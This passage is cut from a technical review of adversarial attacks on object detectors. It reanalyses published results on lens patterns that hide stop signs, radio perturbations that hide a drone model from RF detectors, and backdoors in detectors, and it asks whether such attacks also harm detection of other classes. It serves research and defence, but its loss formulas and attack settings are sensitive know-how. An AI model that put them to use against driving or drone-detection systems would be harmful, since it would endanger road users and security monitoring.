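| 0.4 | 52.70 | 82.69 | 42.5 | 17.3 | 25.2 |
| 0.5 | 51.75 | 81.93 | 43.4 | 18.1 | 25.4 |
| 0.7 | 38.61 | 78.76 | 56.6 | 21.2 | 35.3 |
| 0.9 | 36.55 | 70.45 | 58.6 | 29.6 | 29.1 |

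In both tables, the other classes lose more with each increase in strength. The faintest patterns are not selective, although the other classes' losses of 2 to 5 points could be largely an effect of the labels. In the middle range, the stop signs lose about twice as much as the other classes. Beyond that, extra strength mostly harms the other classes. When the opacity rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the stop signs lose another 2 points and the other classes lose another 8.

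No setting comes close to hiding stop signs completely while sparing the other classes. The gap is largest at an opacity of 0.7, but the AP for stop signs is still 38.6 there, and the AP for the other classes falls by 21 points. Zolfi and colleagues also warn that people can notice the pattern at high opacity. The gap of 25.2 points in the main experiment may be partly due to chance. The pattern with eight ovals hides the signs slightly better than the one with ten, and its gap is almost twice that of the one with seven. Each row gives a single value, so we can't tell how much the gap would vary if the optimisation started from different random ovals.

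### The same pattern on other detectors

The pattern also worked on two detectors that Zolfi and colleagues had not used to optimise it:

| Detector | Stop-sign AP, clean | Stop-sign AP, pattern | Others, clean | Others, pattern | Stop-sign drop | Drop of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 95.17 | 52.70 | 100 | 82.69 | 42.5 | 17.3 |
| YOLOv2 | 81.54 | 57.36 | 59.13 | 54.92 | 24.2 | 4.2 |
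| Faster R-CNN | 94.31 | 54.53 | 78.31 | 70.36 | 39.8 | 8.0 |

On Faster R-CNN, the attack hid the signs almost as well as on YOLOv5, and the other classes lost less than half as much AP in absolute terms. Relative losses are a fairer comparison because the detectors' clean scores differ. The other classes lost 17% of their AP on YOLOv5, 10% on Faster R-CNN and 7% on YOLOv2.

One explanation is that YOLOv5 produced the labels, so the other two detectors start well below 100 on the non-target classes. If the pattern changes one of their boxes, the new box may match the label better or worse, whereas on YOLOv5 every change counts as damage. Alternatively, a pattern optimised for one detector may disturb others less. That would fit the weaker result on YOLOv2, but it fits Faster R-CNN poorly, since the stop signs there lost nearly as much. There is no random control for either detector, so these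 comparisons cannot separate the effect of the optimisation from that of the ovals.

### The printed version

For the physical test, Zolfi and colleagues printed the pattern, stuck it to the lens of a webcam and filmed a screen that played the test videos. They compared the detections with those from the same set-up without anything on the lens, and did so for stop signs and other classes alike. This makes the comparison between the two groups more even than in the digital test, where only the stop signs had human labels. The percentages are miss rates:

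| On the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised pattern | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random pattern | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red film | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan film | 98.9% | 81.6% |

These figures are the study's best evidence for selectivity. Compared with the random pattern, optimisation caused the detector to miss another 21.7% of the stop signs but only another 2.3% of the other objects. Most of the loss among other objects came from having any pattern on the lens. Some of it may even be due to chance, because two recordings of the same screen never match exactly, and Zolfi and colleagues report no second recording with a clear lens to show how many detections change between recordings. Whatever the cause, the detector became considerably worse, missing a fifth of the cars, pedestrians and traffic lights it used to find.

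The attack did not fully hide the target class either. In most scenes, the detector reported the stop sign, but so late that little time remained to react. The 42% therefore reflects late detection of many signs more than a complete failure to detect some of them.

Zolfi and colleagues also put coloured films on the front camera of a Tesla Model X. With a red film the car failed to detect a stop sign, and with a cyan film it displayed a red traffic light as green. These films were plain, although the 2023 survey describes the demonstration as a test of the optimised pattern. In the webcam experiment, plain films of the same colours also hid more than 80% of the other objects, so the Tesla demonstration doesn't show that an attack can hide one class and spare the rest.

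### A radio signal against drone detectors

A more selective attack targets systems that detect drones by their radio transmissions. These systems convert the received signal into a spectrogram, an image with time along one axis and frequency along the other, in which each drone's transmissions appear as blocks. An ordinary object detector then draws boxes around the blocks and labels them with the drone model. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) attacked a system whose detector had four classes: the Mavic 2 Zoom, Mavic Pro, Mavic Air and Matrice 600.

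The attacker transmits an additional signal, the perturbation, to hide one drone model. The receiver picks up the sum of all signals, so the perturbation also mixes with the other drones' transmissions. It is universal and repeats in a loop, so it runs the whole length of every spectrogram. Its average power is at most a tenth of the drone signal's.

The loss has two parts:

L = L_evade + 2 · L_protect

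L_evade = mean of −log(1 − s_i) over all candidate boxes i that match a target drone

L_protect = mean of | s_i,c(attacked) − s_i,c(clean) | over all candidate boxes i and all non-target classes c

In L_evade, s_i is the score that box i gives to the target class. A box matches if its IoU with the drone's true box is at least 0.5. A score of 0.9 contributes 2.30, 0.1 contributes 0.11, and zero contributes nothing. L_protect is the preservation term. Unlike the one for the lens pattern, it covers every candidate box, including those on empty background, so it also discourages false detections of other drones.

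The weight of 2 is not comparable with the 0.10 in the lens study, so the larger number does not mean that the protection is stronger. L_protect is an average over candidate boxes, most of which lie on background and have scores near zero with and without the attack. A large change at the few boxes that contain a drone may therefore hardly affect it.

Gazit and colleagues tested five detectors. The following results are for the Mavic 2 Zoom with white-box access, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a drop of 0.10 corresponds to 10 points in the lens study:

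| Detector | Target AP, clean | Target AP, attacked | Non-target mAP, clean | Non-target mAP, attacked | Non-target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| YOLOv9 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| YOLOv11 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

The attack almost eliminated detections of the target class on all five detectors, and the drop gap ranged from 0.73 to 0.90. The labels are also more reliable than those in the lens study, because Gazit and colleagues derived them from the recordings and checked them by hand instead of taking them from a detector.

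Random noise did not lower the non-target mAP of any detector, so all of the damage to other classes seems to come from the optimised signal, despite a preservation term meant to prevent it. With the lens pattern, much of the damage came from obstruction. The optimised signal did negligible damage on YOLOv9, but on YOLOv8 the three other drone classes lost 18 points on average.

The radio attack may be more selective because it has more numbers to adjust. Its repeating signal consists of 65,536 samples with two numbers each, while the lens pattern has 64 numbers in total. This would fit the argument about adjustable pixels, but the two studies differ in many other ways. For example, the radio detectors distinguish only four classes, and a weak signal does not block anything from the receiver's view.

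### Weaker attacks and other drones

Gazit and colleagues also optimised the signal on substitute detectors in three ways, again for the Mavic 2 Zoom. The values are averages over the five detectors:

| Signal optimised on | Target AP | Non-target mAP |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| The attacked detector itself | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| Substitutes of all five designs together | 0.35 | 0.94 |
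| One substitute of the same design | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Substitutes of the four other designs | 0.52 | 0.95 |

The non-target classes lost 3 to 4 points instead of 10, but the attack also hid the target class less completely. The lens pattern showed the same tradeoff.

For the three other drones, Gazit and colleagues give results only for the signal optimised on all five designs, and describe them as typically similar. The averages are less even than that suggests:

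| Target drone | Target AP, average | Target AP, range | Non-target mAP, average | Non-target mAP, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mavic 2 Zoom | 0.35 | 0.23–0.54 | 0.94 | 0.92–0.97 |
| Mavic Air | 0.33 | 0.04–0.80 | 0.96 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Matrice 600 | 0.41 | 0.03–0.80 | 0.87 | 0.82–0.97 |
| Mavic Pro | 0.62 | 0.23–0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82–0.96 |

The attack works as well for the Mavic Air as for the Mavic 2 Zoom, except on Faster R-CNN, where the Mavic Air keeps an AP of 0.80. It fails most clearly for the Mavic Pro, which kept an AP of 0.90 on YOLOv5 while the mAP of the other three drones was 0.84. There are no clean scores for this case, but they can be bounded using the results for the Mavic 2 Zoom if the recordings are comparable. That drone had a clean AP of 0.95 on YOLOv5, and the other three, including the Mavic Pro, averaged 0.98. Since no AP can exceed 1, the clean average without the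 Mavic Pro must have been at least 0.96. The attack therefore lowered the mAP of the three drones it should have spared by at least 0.12, and the AP of its target by at most 0.10. A preservation term does not guarantee a selective result, even for a similar target on the same detector.

When Gazit and colleagues strengthened the signal, the target AP fell steadily and the non-target mAP did not change. Stronger lens patterns, by contrast, always did more harm to detection of the other classes. Extra signal power may not harm those classes as long as it does not obscure the other signals, whereas more opaque ovals hide more of the scene.

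### The test over the air

Gazit and colleagues then transmitted the signal optimised on all five designs while the four drones were running, at distances of 3, 5 and 7 metres from the antenna. Without the attack, the detectors missed between 0.2% and 9.6% of the transmissions from the target, the Mavic 2 Zoom. With it, Faster R-CNN missed 87.5% to 90.7%, and the YOLO models missed at least 99.5%, except for YOLOv9 at 3 metres, which missed 71.5%.

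The effect is stronger than in the digital test, where the same approach left the target with an AP of 0.23 to 0.54. The different measures may explain part of the gap, because the miss rate counts a drone as missed if its score falls below 0.4, while AP can still count lower-scoring boxes as detections.

For the other three drones together, the miss rates changed as follows:

| Detector | 3 m, clean → attacked | 5 m, clean → attacked | 7 m, clean → attacked |
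|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.6% → 6.8% | 3.3% → 6.5% | 2.1% → 6.7% |
| YOLOv8 | 2.8% → 2.9% | 3.6% → 5.8% | 11.0% → 13.6% |
| YOLOv9 | 2.3% → 3.4% | 1.7% → 12.3% | 1.1% → 5.7% |
| YOLOv11 | 5.2% → 5.1% | 3.9% → 16.0% | 12.3% → 18.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 14.7% → 6.9% | 9.4% → 3.7% | 11.0% → 3.3% |

Gazit and colleagues report that the attack degrades detection of other classes by at most 18.3%. That figure is YOLOv11's miss rate for those classes under attack at 7 metres. It already missed 12.3% at that distance without the attack, so the increase is 6.0 percentage points. The largest increase is 12.1 points, for YOLOv11 at 5 metres, and the average across the four YOLO models and three distances is 4.2 points.

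On Faster R-CNN, the other drones became easier to detect under attack at every distance. The optimised signal may have raised some of this detector's scores for them. Differences between the recordings could also explain the improvement, because the clean and attacked recordings were made one after the other and do not contain identical transmissions. But if all five detectors processed the same recordings, easier signals should also have helped the YOLO models, which did not improve.

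Gazit and colleagues tested idle drones in an office at fixed distances and call their results a proof of concept. They pooled the results for the other three drones in the over-the-air test, so it is unclear whether detection of one drone fell more than detection of the others. As in the lens study, they report no results for a signal optimised without the preservation term.

### Backdoors: selectivity trained into the detector

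Backdoor attacks provide further examples of detectors that miss one class and appear to work normally otherwise. The attacker interferes with training so that the detector behaves normally until a certain trigger appears in the image. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a DETR model to miss every object of a chosen class when a mug is in view, "while leaving other predictions intact". The attack succeeded in 99.78% of cases, but success means only that the detector found no object of the target class. The mAP, 71.71 compared with 72.24 for an untampered model, comes from images without the trigger. Neither number measures how the mug affects detection of the other classes.

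*AnywhereDoor* (2025) describes a backdoor that lets the attacker choose which class to remove each time. On the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, it removed the chosen class with a success rate of 86.2% to 97.5%, depending on the detector. On COCO, the rate was 54.1% to 55.5%, although removing all objects at once succeeded at least 94.9% of the time. Removing a single class is harder partly because classes often appear together. Training the detector to miss the chairs in an image also trains it to keep detecting the person beside them, which can undo its training to miss people. Sample images show a person disappearing while the vehicle next to them is still detected, but not how often this happens.

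*ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a backdoor for the class "person" that succeeded 96.5% of the time on VOC, while YOLOv5's mAP fell only from 72.0 to 71.6. This small drop does not establish that the attack spared the other classes. VOC has 20 classes, so erasing one with an AP of around 70 should lower mAP by about 3.5 points even if the other 19 lose nothing. The mAP probably comes from images without the trigger, or from labels that omit the hidden people. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) criticises the use of mAP for such attacks more generally, because duplicate or misplaced boxes can lower it without any object disappearing. It counts individual objects instead, but its own attack hides any object that carries the trigger, whatever its class.

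Even with complete measurements, backdoors would be weaker evidence about attacks on inputs. Training can adjust millions of weights until only the target class responds to the trigger, while an attacker who controls only the input has to exploit whatever separation between classes the trained network already has. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that backdoor training shifts the mix of classes among the raw candidate boxes away from the mix in the training data, even on images without a trigger. Using this shift, they told tampered from clean detectors with an average accuracy of 96.99% across 288 models. They tested only backdoors that disrupt the whole scene, so a backdoor for a single class may cause a smaller shift.

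## The case that other classes suffer by default

In the two-pixel example, the attacker who considered only the stop sign darkened both pixels, which lowered the car's score by 0.4 although nobody had tried to hide the car. The argument that other classes suffer by default is that most pixels in a real image behave like pixel B, which affects both classes. A detector computes all its class scores from the same features. Many designs also multiply these scores by the same objectness score, and all boxes go through the same final filter. A perturbation that disturbs one class at any of these points should tend to disturb the others, unless the attacker acts to prevent it.

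### Shared features

For each location in the image, the network computes a list of numbers, called features, that respond to edges, colours and shapes. The last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of these features. Every class uses the same features with different weights, so changing one feature changes every class score where its weight is not zero.

Suppose only two features matter. The first responds to any compact shape that stands out from its background, and has a weight of 2 in both the stop-sign score and the car score. The second responds to white lettering on red, and has a weight of 1 for stop signs and 0 for cars. An attack that lowers both features by one unit takes 3 points off the stop-sign score and 2 off the car score. If the attacker can lower only one feature, lowering the first works better, because it takes 2 points off the stop-sign score instead of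 1. The car score then also falls by 2.

In general, let w_t and w_c be the lists of weights for the target class and another class c. If an attack moves the features a small distance ε in the direction that lowers the target score fastest, then

change in the score of class c = −ε · (w_t · w_c) / |w_t|

The product w_t · w_c is positive if the two classes rely on the same features, zero if they rely on different ones, and negative if evidence for one counts against the other. Other classes therefore suffer by default only if most of these products are positive. That is plausible for a detector because it has to tell every class apart from empty background, and features that help with this probably have positive weights for many classes.

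This dependence remains in newer designs. YOLOv8 has separate branches for labels and boxes, which Sapkota and Karkee say reduces interference between the two tasks, but one branch still produces the scores for all classes.

A patch meant to hide one object can change a detector's output across much of the image. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), Hoory, Shapira and colleagues attached screens with adversarial patterns to a parked car to hide it from YOLOv2. For one photograph, they mapped the detector's output in each grid cell. Patches designed to lower only the "car" score changed the highest-scoring class in most cells, not just those on the car. The detector still drew a box around the car but labelled it a person. Many of the other cells probably contained only background, where a different label does not affect the final list of objects, so the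 map does not show that the patches would have hidden anything else.

### Shared objectness

Objectness links the classes more directly. Take a candidate box around a cyclist in YOLOv3, whose independent class scores allow one box to score highly for two classes. The objectness is 0.9, and the class scores are 0.9 for a person and 0.8 for a bicycle:

| Change | Final score, person | Final score, bicycle |
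|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Objectness lowered to 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| Person score lowered to 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

Both changes hide the person at a threshold of 0.5, but only the lower objectness hides the bicycle too.

The multiplication affects only this one box. A car across the street has its own objectness, and its detection suffers only if the perturbation lowers that objectness too. Some attacks on a single class do lower it. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) presents a patch that people can hold in front of their bodies to hide from YOLOv2. Its loss is the highest objectness anywhere in the image. If a car has the highest objectness in a training image, the optimiser tries to lower the car's objectness first, even though the patch is on a person and is meant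 to hide people.

An attacker who doesn't care about other classes may have good reason to choose this loss. Thys and colleagues compared three versions by the share of people that the detector still found:

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers the person score | 77.58% |
| Lowers objectness times person score | 39.31% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.46% |

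The detector found 100% of the people when there was no patch because the detector itself had supplied the labels. The patch that lowered the person score hid 10 percentage points more of the people than random noise did, and the patch that lowered objectness hid 61 points more. Thys and colleagues describe the objectness patch as less specific to one class, but they measured only the detection of people.

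Hoory and colleagues tested the same three losses on their car and got a different ranking. When they filmed the car from behind with one fixed pattern on each of two screens, patches that lowered objectness removed the label "car" in 28% of video frames, patches that lowered the class score did so in 62%, and patches that lowered the product of the two did so in 74%. From the side, the figures were 0%, 9.5% and 90%. Lowering objectness is therefore not always the best way to hide an object.

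Their map of the single photograph also shows the difference in side effects. The objectness patches lowered objectness in all cells, and the detector found nothing. The patches that lowered the product left objectness largely intact. This surprised Hoory and colleagues, who concluded that lowering the class score was easier for the optimiser. The lens pattern of Zolfi and colleagues used the same product, which may be one reason it partly spared the other classes.

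Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, found that attacking objectness can reduce detection across all classes much more than attacking class scores. They changed every pixel of street images slightly to raise one part of YOLOv4's training loss at a time. On three classes from the KITTI driving dataset, the clean mAP was 80.10. At the highest attack strength, the attack on class scores lowered it by 9.59 points and the attack on objectness lowered it by 55.83. On eight traffic classes from COCO, the drops were 3.58 and 47.08 points, respectively.

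These attacks targeted every class, so their results don't measure harm to untargeted classes. Part of the drop comes from false detections. The objectness loss rises both when the detector misses an object and when it reports one on empty background, and Choi and Tian saw many false boxes in their examples. Still, the results suggest that an attacker who can lower objectness across the image will severely harm detection of all classes.

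Faster R-CNN is open to the same mechanism through its region proposals, but YOLOv8 and later models have no objectness output to lower.

### The final filter

Non-maximum suppression, the filter that reduces candidate boxes to a final list of objects, can also connect the classes, though more weakly. Suppose a perturbation creates a false umbrella with a score of 0.95, whose box has an IoU of 0.6 with that of a real car scoring 0.90. If the filter ignores class labels and its IoU threshold is 0.5, it deletes the car. If it treats each class separately, as most implementations do, both boxes remain. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues list non-maximum suppression as a separate point of attack, alongside objectness, features and region proposals.

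An attack on one class could also affect others because all classes share a list capped at 300 proposals in Faster R-CNN, or 300 detections in YOLO26. If a perturbation created hundreds of false candidates with higher scores than the real objects, it could push objects of every class off the list.

The filter may also force attackers to disturb more of the image than they would like. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes can overlap one object. If an attack suppresses only the highest-scoring box, the filter selects the next one. To hide a stop sign, the attack has to suppress all of the sign's boxes, and some of those may also overlap the car behind the sign.

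### An ablation on image classifiers

These mechanisms make damage to other classes plausible, but measuring it requires running the same attack with and without protection for those classes. The clearest test of this kind comes from image classification, where Zhang and colleagues optimised universal perturbations against five target classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. Without an attack, the classifier was right on 65.20% of the images from these five classes and 70.43% of the others.

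In one version, they optimised the perturbation on images of the target classes only. In the others, they added images of the remaining 95 classes and a separate loss that penalised errors on them. In ordinary batches, the target classes supply only one image in twenty, so Zhang and colleagues also tried batches with half of the images from each group. The drops are in percentage points of accuracy:

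| How they optimised the perturbation | Target drop | Drop of other classes | Drop gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target classes only | 63.20 | 53.67 | 9.5 |
| Separate losses, balanced batches | 48.80 | 17.31 | 31.5 |
| Separate losses, ordinary batches | 8.00 | 1.79 | 6.2 |
| As above, target loss weighted 19 times | 48.20 | 19.43 | 28.8 |

The first perturbation reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2% on the target classes and 17% on the other 95, although no images from those 95 were used in the optimisation. This is the best evidence that other classes suffer by default. The last row shows that a protective loss with a suitable weight achieved almost the same result as the balanced batches, so the batches were not essential.

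Zhang and colleagues report no test with random noise, so some of the 53.67 points could be damage that any noise of this strength would do. Their results on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, suggest that this share is small. There, a perturbation optimised on one network, VGG16, lowered the accuracy of a very different one, ResNet152, by less than 1 point for both target and non-target classes. Shared features would explain the damage to other classes, but the experiment doesn't test this, and Zhang and colleagues leave the reason open.

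A later study from the same group supports the result. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021), Benz, Zhang and colleagues optimised a separate universal perturbation for each class, using only images of that class. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, each perturbation lowered accuracy on its own class to around 10% or less. Benz and colleagues write that such perturbations still attack other classes "very effectively", but they give no figures for this.

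By contrast, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes perturbations for medical images that were optimised against one type of tissue and had little effect on the others. The paper attributes this to the attack's class-specific design, but Benz and colleagues used a similar design. So even among classifiers, an attack that ignores other classes does not always damage them.

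### From classifiers to detectors

In a classifier, the classes compete for a single label. Benz and colleagues found that a universal perturbation against all of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy for every class except birds. They cite earlier work in which such perturbations contained features of one dominant class. If a perturbation looks like a bird to the classifier, it can make the classifier label both cats and ships as birds, and the classifier cannot also report the cat. A detector, by contrast, can report a false bird in one place and a real cat in another.

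In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) give an example that fits this difference. They pasted a well-known patch that makes classifiers report a toaster into a photograph of several objects, and Faster R-CNN still recognised all of them. This is only one image, and the patch was optimised for classifiers, so it may have failed to transfer to a detector.

The perturbation in the ablation covered the whole image, including every non-target object. The closest equivalent for a detector is a pattern on the lens, while a patch on a stop sign leaves the pixels of a nearby car unchanged. But a detector can also mistake an object for background, which a classifier has no label for, and lower objectness can cause such misses in all classes at once. The sizes of the drops on CIFAR-100 are therefore a poor guide to those on a detector, which could be larger or smaller.

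Wu and colleagues provide the nearest equivalent on a detector. They optimised three patches, one each on images of people, horses and buses, and tested each on all 20 classes of PASCAL VOC. As a control they used a plain grey patch. The means for the other 19 classes follow from their AP values for each class:

| Patch | Own class, clean | Own class, grey patch | Own class, optimised patch | Other 19, clean | Other 19, grey patch | Other 19, optimised patch |
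|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 83.3 | 35.8 | 5.5 | 75.0 | 17.0 | 5.3 |
| Horse | 84.5 | 22.7 | 27.9 | 74.9 | 17.7 | 15.3 |
| Bus | 82.9 | 26.9 | 18.4 | 75.0 | 17.5 | 14.3 |

The grey patch alone removed more than three quarters of the other classes' AP, so the patches must have covered much of each object. The experiment therefore shows whether a pattern made to hide people also hides a cow when placed on the cow, but not whether a patch on a person hides a cow beside that person.

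Compared with the grey control patch, the person patch lowered AP for people by a further 30.3 points and mean AP for the other classes by a further 11.7 points, when that mean was only 17 under the grey patch. The other two patches differed little from the control, and the horse patch hid horses less well than the grey patch did. A patch that fails to hide its own class provides little evidence about damage to other classes.

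Wu and colleagues suggest that the person patch works so broadly because people appear together with most other classes. Their loss could cause this because it adds up the scores of all candidate boxes in the image. For two-stage detectors, these are objectness scores, so a training image of a man with a dog also optimises the patch against the dog. Some of the damage may come from the choice of loss and training images, not only from features that the classes share.

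### How far one patch can reach

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, tested whether a patch can harm the detection of objects that it doesn't cover. They used YOLOv3 with the 80 classes of COCO. Their patch measured 80 to 120 pixels on each side in images of 416 by 416 pixels, or about 4% to 8% of the area. They optimised it at random positions, with small rotations and changes of brightness, and kept its pixel values within the valid range for an image. With the patch at random positions in the test images, mAP fell from 55.4 to 13.8. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, it fell from 40.9 to 7.2.

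The attack raised the detector's loss for every object in the training images, whatever its class. It therefore shows how far a patch's effects can extend, but not how much an attack on one class would harm detection of the others. Under attack, AP ranged from 1.27 for zebras to 34.69 for cars. The patch had developed zebra-like stripes, so false zebra detections on the patch may partly explain the low zebra AP.

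When Lee and Kolter tested a printed patch with a webcam, its effect was generally weaker on objects farther from the patch. They had to enlarge the patch to suppress distant objects, and it failed on those that the detector reported with high confidence. In *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, Li and Shafto (2024) also disrupted the detection of one object by altering another that did not overlap it. Their attack succeeded on all five detectors they tested.

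DPatch, the attack that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2018, seemed to have an even greater reach. It is a small square, by default in the top left corner of the image, and it aims to make the detector report the patch and ignore everything else. The "targeted" versions have a label that the detector should give to the patch. That label is not the class the attacker wants to hide. These are some of the AP values for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, with means calculated from all 20 classes:

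| Class | No patch | Patch without a label | Patch labelled "tv" | Patch labelled "bike" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike | 80.20 | 3.20 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Car | 86.70 | 9.80 | 0.08 | 30.19 |
| Chair | 55.70 | 11.20 | 0.00 | 13.79 |
| Dog | 87.40 | 0.30 | 9.09 | 35.77 |
| Person | 78.60 | 1.69 | 9.09 | 23.02 |
| Train | 76.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 41.09 |
| Mean of 20 classes | 75.3 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 25.4 |

The mean scores that Liu and colleagues report do not always match their per-class scores. For the patch without a label on YOLO, they report an mAP of 0.00, but the 20 class scores average 3.4. The value 9.09 is one eleventh of 100. The benchmark's AP averages precision at eleven recall levels, so a class gets about this score if its top-ranked box is correct and the detector finds almost nothing else.

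The attack in the last column was designed to make the detector report a bicycle at the patch in every image. Such false detections alone can make the AP for bicycles very low, so the bicycle AP of 0.03 doesn't show that the attack selectively hid bicycles. The other classes lost about two thirds of their AP, leaving them with between 9 and 41.

Lee and Kolter found a more basic problem with DPatch. Its optimisation never limited pixels to valid values, so the patches could contain colours that no image file or printer can reproduce. When they repeated the method on YOLOv3, mAP fell from 55.4 to 9.21 without this limit but only to 39.6 with it. They describe the valid version as only marginally better than a random image. The table's per-class values are therefore not evidence of what a real patch can do to objects elsewhere in the scene.

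This comparison is also a rough control for Lee and Kolter's own patch, which lowered mAP by 42 points. If a random image leaves mAP slightly above 39.6, then covering part of the scene accounts for up to 16 of those points, and optimisation for at least 26.

They also report that the detector often recognised the valid DPatch with high confidence and still found the other objects. A patch can therefore cause a strong false detection without suppressing detections elsewhere, even though the same network produces them all.

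### When the attacker tries to spare the other classes

Most of these attacks were not designed to spare other classes. Lee and Kolter, Liu and colleagues, and Choi and Tian set out to harm all classes, while Thys and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used losses that could also suppress other classes. Their results therefore cannot show that the damage is unavoidable. In the two detector studies that included a loss term to preserve other classes, those classes lost an average of between 2 and 18 points when the attack was optimised on the detector being tested.

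Adding a loss term to protect the other classes can leave an attack almost as effective on its targets. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' attack on five target classes lowered accuracy on the other five by 54.04 points without such a term and by 10.18 points with one. The drop on the target classes went from 84.64 to 81.86 points.

On CIFAR-100, protecting the other classes weakened the attack on the target classes more. It reduced the other classes' drop by 36 points, but the target drop also shrank by 14. With a more aggressive loss for the target classes, the target drop stayed at 63.40 points, and the other classes still dropped 47.12 points despite the protective loss. Zhang and colleagues considered this combination badly balanced, so a better one might spare the other classes more. The larger number of classes could explain the larger trade-off, although the two tests also used different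 networks.

Other classes suffered some damage even with the best loss functions. Zhang and colleagues attacked 20 groups of related classes in CIFAR-100 on two networks, and the other classes lost 12 to 24 points in all 40 cases. They say it is theoretically impossible for a perturbation not to affect other classes, but they offer no proof.

Protection of other classes may also fail on a network for which the attacker did not optimise it. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet152 to create a perturbation against aircraft in ImageNet. On that network, the other classes lost 16.1 points and aircraft lost 78.7. On VGG16, the other classes lost 25.4 points, although aircraft lost only 54.7. The lens pattern and the radio signal, by contrast, did less damage to other classes on detectors for which they had not been optimised.

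There is therefore still good reason to expect some attacks on detectors to harm other classes by default, especially attacks that lower objectness across the image or place the same pattern over objects of many classes. To measure this harm, researchers would have to optimise the same pattern against one class with and without a term that preserves detection of the others, then compare how much detection of the other classes falls for an equal drop in the target class, which neither detector study did.

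## Whether distance from the patch protects other classes

An attack can leave detection of other classes intact even if its loss doesn't include them, because it may change only a small part of the image. A patch on a stop sign doesn't change the pixels of a car across the street, and the detector relies mainly on those pixels to find the car. Whether this protects the car's detection depends on how far across the image a pixel can influence the network's output.

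### How far a pixel's influence extends

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of the previous layer, often 3 by 3 positions. With each additional layer, an output depends on a larger area of the image, called its theoretical receptive field. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives the example of three layers with 3 by 3 windows, after which this area is 7 by 7 pixels. The area grows faster when layers move their window by more than one position at a time. A pixel outside the theoretical receptive field cannot affect the output.

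Pixels inside the theoretical receptive field differ greatly in influence, because the central ones have many more paths to the output. When a single row of pixels passes through three layers with windows three positions wide, the central pixel has 7 paths to the output, its neighbours have 6, the next pixels have 3 and the outermost have 1. In the full 7 by 7 square, the central pixel has 49 paths and each corner pixel has 1.

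Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that in many cases this influence approaches a bell curve as the number of layers grows. In the simplest case, with n layers, windows k positions wide and equal weights throughout, the standard deviation of the curve in pixels is

σ = √( n (k² − 1) / 12 )

With 20 layers and 3 by 3 windows, the theoretical receptive field is 41 pixels wide, but the standard deviation σ of the influence along a row is only 3.7 pixels. About 95% of that influence therefore comes from the middle 15 pixels. The region with a noticeable influence is called the effective receptive field. Its width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, so it takes up a smaller share of the theoretical field in deeper networks.

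Luo and colleagues also examined a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Its theoretical receptive field was 505 by 505 pixels. Its effective receptive field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and almost 150 afterwards, when it covered about 7% of the theoretical area. If a detector behaves similarly, a patch 200 pixels away from a car should have little effect on the car's score.

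However, this measurement describes how an output responds on average to a small change in a single pixel. An adversarial patch changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, and these changes are optimised together so that their effects add up. Even pixels with a weak influence may matter if there are enough of them.

### A patch in the corner

The corner patch of Saha and colleagues tests how much such distant pixels can affect detection. It is 100 by 100 pixels in a 416 by 416 image, or 5.8% of the area, and starts 5 pixels from the top and left edges. The detector, YOLOv2, divides the image into a 13 by 13 grid of cells, each 32 pixels wide, and the patch overlaps 16 of the 169 cells. According to Saha and colleagues, YOLOv2 is deep enough that the receptive fields of its final layer span the whole image, so the patch could also hide objects in the other 153 cells.

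For each of the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC, the experiment used only images in which no object of that class overlapped the patch. Each image had its own patch, optimised to lower the probability of the class at the places where its objects were. The loss did not include objectness or a term to preserve the detection of other classes. False detections on the patch did not count, so the attack could lower the score only by affecting the detection of real objects.

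These patches lowered the mean AP of the attacked class by 20.6 points, while the control patches had no effect. Universal patches, one per class and tested on new images, lowered it from 76.85 to 56.24. Saha and colleagues also tested universal patches on KITTI's street images, where the top left corner rarely contains people or cars. AP fell from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people.

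The effect depended heavily on the size of the patch, as the supplement by Saha and colleagues shows:

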